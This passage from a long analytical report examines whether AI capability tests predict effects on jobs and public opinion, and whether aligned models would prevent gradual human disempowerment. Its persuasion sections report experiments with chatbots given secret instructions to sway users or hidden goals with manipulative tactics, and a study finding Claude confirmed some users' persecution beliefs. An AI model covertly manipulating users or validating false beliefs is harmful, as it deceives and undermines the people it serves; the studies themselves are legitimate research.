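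A better reason to treat automated research differently from job losses is that the developer is also the user. Anthropic knows how many researchers it employs and how much computing power they have, and it can tell them to stop. It lacks that knowledge of a translation agency and has no authority over one. The distinction is sensible, but it separates effects inside the company from effects outside it, and an effect on society can begin in either place.

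One argument for keeping societal impact out of safety decisions is that a threshold can't depend on an observed change with several possible causes. The research thresholds weaken this argument, because all three companies have one that does. A threshold for unemployment might still fail, since a developer would lack the data and other companies could sell the same service. But evaluations of safety and societal impact can already share some evidence. The staffing records that METR used to study acceleration at Anthropic might also show whether the company still hires as many junior engineers as it used to.

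## Whether capability tests predict effects on jobs and opinions

Capability tests have so far predicted societal effects badly, with one partial exception. A rating of how much of each occupation's work AI could do predicted which occupations would later have fewer jobs for young people. If capability tests predicted societal effects closely, a developer could use one set of tests before release to learn both how dangerous a model was and how many jobs it would eliminate, and would not need to measure societal effects separately.

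### Four steps from a test score to a lost job

Suppose a new model does 90% of the bookkeeping tasks in a test as well as a professional, up from 60% for the previous model. Before a bookkeeper loses her job as a result, the model has to do as well on a real client's accounts, where receipts are missing and some entries can't be explained. Firms then have to adopt the model and reorganize, because a firm that only gives its bookkeepers the model gets faster bookkeepers but still employs all of them.

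Finally, the total amount of work has to fall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. Suppose the model halves the hours needed for a set of accounts, and the price drops. If small businesses then order 50% more accounts, bookkeepers' total hours fall by a quarter, but if orders triple, they rise by half. A test of bookkeeping skill can't show how many accounts customers will want.

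### Two tests of paid work

Researchers have built tests from ordinary paid work, and these give capability testing its best chance of predicting effects on jobs.

OpenAI's test, GDPval, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2026). An expert needs about seven hours for the average task, according to an earlier version of the paper (*GDPval*, 2025). To score a model, an expert in the field ranks its work and a professional's side by side, without knowing which is which, according to the research group Epoch AI. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports a win rate of 70.9% against professionals as of December 2025.

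The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The fields include architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025).

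At the end of 2025, a forecaster who relied on GDPval would have expected AI to match professionals at most office work, while one who relied on the Remote Labor Index would have expected it to finish almost nothing. In both tests, human judges compare AI's work with a professional's. The results probably differ mostly because the tests cover different kinds of work, and many employers need both. GDPval's tasks come from mainly digital occupations and end in a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of visual and audio work and requires a finished product that a client would accept.

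The format of an answer may also affect how judges score it. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (The Decoder, September 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval's plain-text tasks, but 46% of those involving PDFs and 48% of those involving slides. The model may have been better at the PDF and slide tasks, or the judges may have liked its layout.

Scores also go out of date quickly. About eight months after the Remote Labor Index launched, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the index's 240 projects, which were worth $600 each on average, according to The Decoder. The next best model, Opus 4.8, completed 8.3%, and both results predate GPT-6 Astra.

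Differences between the leading models' scores can be too small to support a forecast. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models by Elo rating on its own version of GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so an employer could swap one model for the other and barely notice.

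### How 180% more coding became 30% more software

Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can follow a gain in skill most of the way to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately.

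The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

| Stage of the work | Output with the tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
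| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared program) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (new versions for users) | 1.3 |

In the study by Demirer and colleagues, commits, the main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The study did not assign the tools at random, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including running the same analysis on tools without AI. Randomized trials of autocomplete also found a gain, though a smaller one. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies with 4,867 developers and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks.

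Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. Before new code reaches users, someone usually has to review it, fit it into the rest of the program and decide to release it, and AI had sped up those stages much less. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for too little of another. At an elasticity of zero, extra code is useless without extra review. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, close to that extreme.

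A simplified version of their model, with one stage instead of several, shows what this implies. Let code and human review both start at 1 and, purely for illustration, carry equal weight:

software = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If review stays the same, doubling code raises software by 21%, increasing code tenfold raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply adds almost nothing more. If code and review both double, software doubles.

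A coding test measures only how well a model writes code, but a company's output also depends on people reviewing that code. A model that wrote ten times as much good code as its predecessor might therefore change output very little. Output might change far more with a model that was no better at writing code but could replace the reviewers. The link between test scores and output could go from weak to strong quite suddenly, once models took over the last stage done by people.

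The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people haven't found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the effects could differ.

Modest growth in releases doesn't protect programmers' jobs, either. A company that can write far more code with the same staff but releases only 30% more software may decide it has too many people writing code. The bottleneck between writing and releasing software limits the benefit to customers, but it may do little to protect junior developers hired to write code.

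### What has happened to employment

Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that more than two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI tools in early 2026. Most used general-purpose tools for tasks such as administration and sales, and the economic effects were still small. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In France, then, adopting the tools has not yet led most firms to reorganize their work.

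The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", a rating of how far language models could do or help with the tasks in each occupation. Other researchers had produced the rating with GPT-4, so it closely resembles a capability test.

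Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

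The exposure rating predicted quite well which occupations young people would later do badly in. But it couldn't identify whom AI would affect within an occupation, because experienced workers in the same jobs showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge learned from books and courses while making practical experience more valuable. If so, a test built from exam questions would overstate the threat to a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience.

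Young people's employment also varied with how people used AI. It fell mainly in occupations where users had AI do tasks for them, and it was flat or rising where they used AI to help with their own work. This distinction comes from real conversations with Claude, and such data exist only once people are using a model.

It is still uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked, and that it persists when they exclude technology firms. However, the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Some of it also appeared before ChatGPT came out, and it is larger in ADP's data, where big firms are overrepresented, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore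 present their results as descriptive. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

The pattern in France is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where generative AI could most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the bank's estimate at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations. Yet the total number of employees did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively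 and other firms.

The French figures are compatible because fewer people also left their jobs. A firm with 1,000 employees might normally hire 100 people a year and lose 100. If it hires 80 and loses 80, it still has 1,000 employees, but 20 people who would have started there have to look elsewhere. Someone who checked a capability test against total employment would conclude that nothing had happened. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 economy-wide indicators of change due to AI, and as of May, seven showed no evidence of such change.

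These studies don't show that high scores are harmless or that low scores are reassuring. In July 2025, the gap in young people's employment was 15%. Three months later, the best AI agent could complete only one in forty projects on the Remote Labor Index. If AI caused even half of that gap, anyone judging its effect on jobs from that score would have greatly underestimated it. A model can reduce the demand for juniors without finishing whole projects, by doing enough of the routine work that a senior colleague can manage without one.

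### How persuasive models are in experiments

For opinions, too, several conditions must hold before what a model can do in a test affects society. The model must be able to change someone's mind in a conversation, and the effect must last and carry over to other subjects and countries. People must also have such conversations with the model outside the test.

AI models are very good at changing people's views in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first two, the models moved people's views by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four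 world champions, moved them by about 8 points more than the neutral chat, even though they had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

The models' advantage seems to come from producing more text in less time. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far views moved, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

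The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. When participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

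General capability also predicts persuasiveness poorly. The University of Oxford (2025) summarized an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in which researchers trained very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge commercial ones. A developer that tested only its largest model for persuasion could miss the risk from a small model that someone else had trained for a campaign.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examined whether results carry over from one setting to another. It described nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour a particular policy, investment or health product. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others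 to a version that had the goal but no such instructions. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. All participants could then act on their opinions, including by committing money.

The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by topic and country. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own account of the work, that success on one topic did not predict success on another, and that the model was least effective on health. So a developer that tested a model on investment advice in Britain would not know from that test how well it could manipulate patients in India.

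Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and compared this with how often people changed their minds. The frequency of tactics did not consistently predict success, so developers testing a model before release cannot rely on counting tactics in transcripts as a cheaper substitute for recruiting thousands of people. King adds that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them, which limits what the tests behind Google's manipulation threshold can establish.

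### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether persuasive conversations happen when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice input that ran on two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2. American voters used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

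For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion moved it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so it may have had no effect on that question. On a more sensitive index of three questions, covert persuasion probably had a small effect.

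The researchers also tested the same two models in a separate online experiment of the usual kind, so readers can compare a test score with an effect in everyday use. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views vary.

| How people encountered the persuasion | Shift in views on basic income |
|---|---|
| One conversation in the separate online test, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 |
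| One conversation in the separate online test, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.56 |
| One open conversation at the end of the eight weeks | 0.36 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, estimate for people it reached | 0.07 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, everyone in the group | 0.03 |

The online test gave results roughly 16 to 24 times as large as the effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use. Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up in ordinary use. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Passing remarks are also weaker than an argument, and the sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

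People given the covert version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but lose more customers.

Velez and colleagues studied one issue that most Americans don't feel strongly about, which should have made persuasion easier. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train the models to persuade, as a determined company could. The experiment measured the effect of arguments, so it provides little evidence about people who let a chatbot judge for them without hearing any argument.

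Covert influence may work better when the user has already raised the subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbots had a strong effect. Someone who asks for a book has invited a recommendation, but few people ask for one about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked how to vote in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

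*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This absence is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a covert campaign would try to avoid detection. A small average effect could still be harmful, because a shift of 1 point could decide a close referendum.

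### What weak prediction means for a safety grade

The evidence supports measuring effects on jobs and opinions separately from capabilities. A developer can't use coding tests to predict how many junior programmers companies will hire, or persuasion experiments to predict how an election will go.

But the same evidence is another reason not to take a good safety grade as reassurance about a model's societal impact. GDPval and the persuasion experiments are much more closely related to jobs and opinions than the hacking and weapons tests that determine most safety grades, yet even they predict effects on jobs and opinions poorly. A bad grade is just as uninformative about societal impact. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra implies that the model is excellent at programming, but Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that its effect on the software industry will depend heavily on how firms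 review and release code.

Capability tests predict effects on jobs and opinions poorly, so a release threshold based on them would block the wrong models. This also weakens the case for such thresholds and favors monitoring the effects after release and being ready to respond.

### Forecasts that someone can check

None of these studies was designed to measure how well capability tests predict societal effects. If developers published forecasts when they released a model, outside researchers could test this directly by comparing the forecasts with what happened later.

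Brynjolfsson and colleagues already publish indicators that could be used to check such forecasts. The gap in young people's employment widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months, and extending that trend gives about 23% for June 2027. Suppose a developer predicted 30% because a new model scored well on tests of paid work. A result of 29% would suggest that the scores contained useful information, while 23% would suggest that they added nothing to the trend. One forecast could be right by luck, but a developer could make a separate one for each of GDPval's 44 occupations. After several releases, it would be fairly clear whether hiring changed most in the occupations where test scores rose most.

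Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs would have to cover all AI models together, because employers use several and switch between them. To isolate the effect of one model, a developer could give early access to a random half of the firms that applied for it, then compare hiring in the two halves. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is less reliable, since a firm may adopt it because it was already planning to hire fewer people. Random access would solve that problem, but the results could still be misleading if firms with the model took customers from firms without it. Hiring might then fall most at the firms that never used it.

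For opinions, researchers could repeat Velez and colleagues' experiment with ten or more models that differ widely in persuasiveness, and check whether the models that are most persuasive in short tests also have the largest effects over eight weeks. The original experiment can't show this because its chatbot service used a mix of two models. The experiment also took more than three months from first enrolment to final survey, so a developer that started such a study on release day would get the results after many of its customers had moved to a newer model.

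## Whether well-aligned models would still reduce human influence

Some AI safety researchers think aligned models, which reliably do what they were meant to do, would help people keep their influence, so gradual disempowerment would not happen in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. If these researchers are right, a developer that tested thoroughly for misalignment would already be dealing with much of the problem and would have less reason to evaluate societal impact separately.

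### What a loyal model could do for its user

A bookkeeper's AI model could warn her a year before firms in her city stopped hiring. If the council planned to let AI decide benefit claims, the model could read the 400-page proposal, explain what she stood to lose and file an objection for her. It could also find 3,000 residents with the same complaint and draft terms that all of them would accept. Ordinary people often lose political fights because organizing takes more time than any of them can spare, and models could do most of the organizing.

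AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others argue that models aligned to one person or organization would at some point start addressing the loss of human influence on that user's behalf. This implies that people would lose their influence only if their models weren't really working for them, so gradual disempowerment would reduce to the alignment problem.

Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They recommend developing "AI delegates" that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is replacing people, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. But they don't think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is enough, because a society can drift away from what people want even when every system follows its assigned goals.

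### Two firms with loyal models

Suppose Adler and Brandt are the only accountancy firms in a city. Each has 200 staff and earns $10 million a year in profit, and AI could replace 150 of each firm's staff. If only one firm replaces them, it can cut its prices and take many of the other's clients. If both do, they compete on price until most of the savings go to clients and both firms have thinner margins than before. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with Adler's first.

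| | Brandt keeps its staff | Brandt replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Adler keeps its staff | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| Adler replaces its staff | 16, 2 | 7, 7 |

If Brandt keeps its staff, Adler earns $16 million by replacing its own and $10 million by keeping them. If Brandt replaces its staff, Adler earns $7 million by doing the same and $2 million by keeping its own. So Adler does better by replacing its staff whatever Brandt does, and Brandt is in the same position. Both firms therefore replace their staff and earn $7 million each instead of $10 million, and 300 people lose their jobs. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

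If each of the two owners has a perfectly loyal model and asks it what to do, each model will recommend replacing the staff, because that is the best choice for its user. Neither model has deceived anyone or disobeyed an instruction, so a developer that tested them for sabotage, deception or resistance to shutdown would find nothing wrong.

Research on industrial robots suggests that this kind of pressure is real. *Humans in the Loop*, an MIT report on how companies use generative AI (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), notes that firms that adopted robots have on average gained jobs and profits, but that firms without robots may have declined because the adopters became more competitive. Someone who studied only the adopters would conclude that automation creates jobs, and would miss any losses at the other firms.

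However, loyal models wouldn't have to stop at giving advice. They could point out that both owners would earn more if both kept their staff, and then negotiate a deal. Suppose each firm promises to keep its staff for as long as the other does. Adler could break the deal and earn 16 this year, but it would then earn 7 in every later year. If *d* is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to Adler today, keeping the deal pays if

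10 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 16 + 7*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which is true whenever *d* is at least two thirds. Most firms are more patient than that. So two firms could probably cooperate, and their models might make it easier by checking that both sides were keeping their word.

Cooperation would be harder in a real market. A third firm could open with almost no human staff and undercut the other two. The city's small businesses would also object to a deal that kept accountancy expensive, and a competition authority might treat the deal as a cartel.

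The example also changes if replacing the staff at both firms leaves each with a profit of $12 million instead of $7 million. The owners would then prefer replacing everyone to keeping them, so only the 300 employees would want a deal. Their models could explain the situation perfectly and draft an excellent proposal, but the employees would have little to offer because the owners no longer need their work. This is the most serious difficulty for the alignment objection, because a good representative helps people use the bargaining power they have, and gradual disempowerment is the loss of that power.

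Much therefore depends on whether people solve shared problems more easily when everyone has better advice. For example, two neighbours who each hire an excellent lawyer may settle their dispute in a week or fight it through three courts.

Developers could instead align models with the interests of humanity as a whole, so that Adler's model would refuse to help with the layoffs. Adler would then have a reason to buy a different model. The dispute is also partly about words, because Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for economies and governments as well as for AI systems. If solving alignment includes making the whole economy serve people, then gradual disempowerment is an alignment problem, but no developer's tests of a single model come close to assessing the whole economy.

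### Could people keep their influence by owning AI?

People who no longer work could still influence the economy as shareholders or by spending a publicly funded income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this might keep people comfortable. They distinguish "absolute" disempowerment from "relative" disempowerment. In the first, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In the second, people are well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy.

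The second outcome requires only a difference in growth rates. Suppose a country's families own half of its wealth, and their half grows by 3% a year. The other half belongs to AI companies in which the families have no stake, and it grows by 12% a year. After twenty years, the families are 80% richer, but they own only about 16% of the country's wealth.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical parallel from an essay by Millidge, in which the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' wealth was largely in land, though, and a family with shares in the railways and cotton mills would have done better. A public fund that owned part of every AI company could likewise keep up, provided that it invested in new companies early and didn't pay out too much of its income. The example also doesn't show that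 people in general can lose power, because the entrepreneurs were human too.

A harder problem for the ownership objection is that shares have value only if a government enforces the owner's rights. Ownership can therefore protect people's influence only while they also have some influence over the state.

### Votes and laws

Voters could make the state tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that protecting human influence would then depend on politics instead of the economy. The government would gain economic leverage over citizens, because they would rely on it for income while it no longer relied on them for taxes. Even if elections continued, politicians could increasingly rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws.

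Pensioners' votes still win them generous treatment, but they are only a partial counterexample, because they live among workers who expect to need a pension themselves and human officials run the pension system. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when nearly everyone depends on a state that needs hardly any of them.

A law could solve the problem of the two accountancy firms. If the city imposed a fine of more than $6 million a year on any firm that replaced its staff, both firms would do better to keep theirs. Kulveit and colleagues recommend similar measures, including required human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. But they expect these to work mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to get around it, and a country that enforces it strictly may fall behind one that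 doesn't.

Yet countries have often kept expensive rules despite foreign competition. Many banned child labour and limited working hours when their rivals had not. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments accepted those costs partly because they needed healthy workers and soldiers. It is hard to know how much that need mattered, because every modern government has had it.

### Would people put up with it?

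Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In an August 2026 critique, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account, which ends with people losing control, and Kasirzadeh's, which ends with society collapsing, both skip several causal steps leading to these outcomes.

The first missing step is interpretation. People respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if a company lays off staff after bad business decisions and the public blames AI, people will be angry at AI even though it did not cause the layoffs.

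People then have to organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, in part to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. He also expects a countermovement of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI.

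Institutions also matter because they can make early decisions hard to reverse. Britain, for example, settled a long fight over the width of railway tracks with a law in 1846. Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union, with its strong tradition of workers' rights, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and China's government can control both AI companies and public debate more tightly.

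Jedlička points to two opposite psychological reactions. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI is taking away their freedom and try to get it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

He concludes that the future is likely to branch in many directions. Fear of advanced AI could even cause a "social singularity", his term for an upheaval that changes or stops the development of advanced AI before it arrives.

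The original paper includes more of these steps than he allows. He writes that its feedback loops only make the danger worse, but Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to the possibility that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. They answer that the same connections can spread harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public opinion. It's an odd example, since the industry later lost many of those battles, and governments in much of the world now tax tobacco heavily and restrict its advertising.

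Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt. Like Drago and Laine, they think AI could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and they add that better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it started. People would therefore have to resist before the government automated its police and army.

But the paper says little about the years before that deadline, when AI might already have taken many jobs while the police and soldiers were still human. Jedlička's critique is most convincing for this period. Angry voters and strikers would still have real power, and the paper doesn't explain why they wouldn't use it. It also says little about differences between countries. It explains why cautious countries might fall behind, but it doesn't show that people would lose influence everywhere.

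Jedlička's critique has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Resistance doesn't always work, and he notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A government that crushed an uprising might end up stronger. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and he leaves it to future research to specify when each of his mechanisms would be decisive. So he gives good reasons to doubt that people will lose control quietly, but weaker reasons to expect them to keep it.

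### Evidence from conversations

Two studies from 2026 offer early evidence about how AI affects people's control over their own lives and work. One of them, *Who's in Charge?*, looked at individuals. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for three dangers: that a user would come to believe something false, that they would hand over moral judgements to Claude, or that Claude would take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Using models for this let the researchers study patterns without reading people's chats.

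| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

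In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, and some who sent them immediately regretted it; a typical comment was "it wasn't me". The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

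*Who's in Charge?* is also directly relevant to the alignment objection, which assumes that models will tell people things they don't want to hear. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They gave lower ratings only after some kinds of actual harm, such as when they had sent a message they regretted. Training models mainly to please users could therefore make the models worse at protecting users' interests.

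The researchers tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that could lead to a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each of these 32 times. The answers the preference model rated highest were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. At the end of 2025, a standard method for making models better behaved therefore did little to prevent disempowering answers. This is stronger evidence about current training than about how a truly aligned model would behave.

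The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. The cause is unclear. New models came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but the mix of people who gave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

These results describe one company's customers, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what a person did next. The study also deliberately separates empowerment from power. By its definition, a bookkeeper who understands why her firm is replacing her and objects in her own words isn't disempowered, even if nobody listens, but a prime minister who lets a chatbot decide what she thinks is disempowered despite her great influence.

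### Evidence from companies

Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah's team conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies, mostly large and well established, in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The team also met with representatives of more than 50 organizations. Google's Digital Future Initiative was one of the project's two funders.

The study found that workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, for instance, a model drafted replies to patients' messages, so doctors only had to edit the drafts. The study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some companies used AI to let beginners do harder work, while others needed as much expertise as before, or more, to check the AI's output.

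Supervising AI models can give people more influence or less. Armstrong and Shah point out that people who oversee nuclear plants have interesting and well-paid jobs, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less. A doctor who rewrites half of the messages a model drafts for her patients still decides what they hear. If she has to approve 400 drafts a day, she probably doesn't, although both jobs would count as having a "human in the loop".

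The companies also differed a lot in how they used AI, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have substantial discretion over how it affects jobs. At one insurance company, staff proposed more than 300 uses in 2023 and managers selected about 30. The differences between companies are some evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, because if competition left firms no choice, similar firms should behave in similar ways. But these were early experiments with weaker models than today's. The companies often couldn't tell which uses were worthwhile, and competition can't force firms to copy the best method before anyone knows what it is.

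Most of the interviewees were managers, who may see their employees' influence differently from the employees themselves. The study also couldn't show what happened to competitors outside the sample or people the companies never hired. Armstrong and Shah say that their evidence concerns how individual firms adopt AI, not the combined effect on the labour market.

Adding up many such studies wouldn't measure human influence across a society. Every company could keep a person in charge of its AI while competition forced all of them to approve the same decisions. Conversely, most companies could lay off half their staff while voters kept full control of the government and taxed the profits. Researchers would need to study how people, firms and the state influence one another, such as whether a change in public opinion still leads to a change in the law.

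### What would count for and against the thesis

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content people still create. For politics, they would watch how complicated laws become and how far courts, policymakers and security forces rely on AI. They don't say what level of any indicator should cause alarm, and they leave the search for tipping points to future research.

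Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, not how much influence people have. An AI system could draft every law in a country and still write exactly what the voters wanted. Watching what happens when people try to change something would be more informative. The following observations are this reference's suggestions, and each would need several years of data.

| What to watch | Would support the thesis | Would count against it |
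|---|---|---|
| Firms that keep people in charge of major decisions | They lose customers to firms that don't, in most industries | They hold their own |
| Costly laws that protect human roles | Governments repeal them or stop enforcing them | The laws last, and other countries copy them |
| Popular policies that AI companies oppose | They become law less often than they used to | They become law about as often as before |
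| Household spending as a share of the economy | It falls along with the share of income that goes to workers | It holds up even if workers' share falls |
| Organizations that try to take work back from AI | They fail, or give up because of the cost | They manage it within a year or so |

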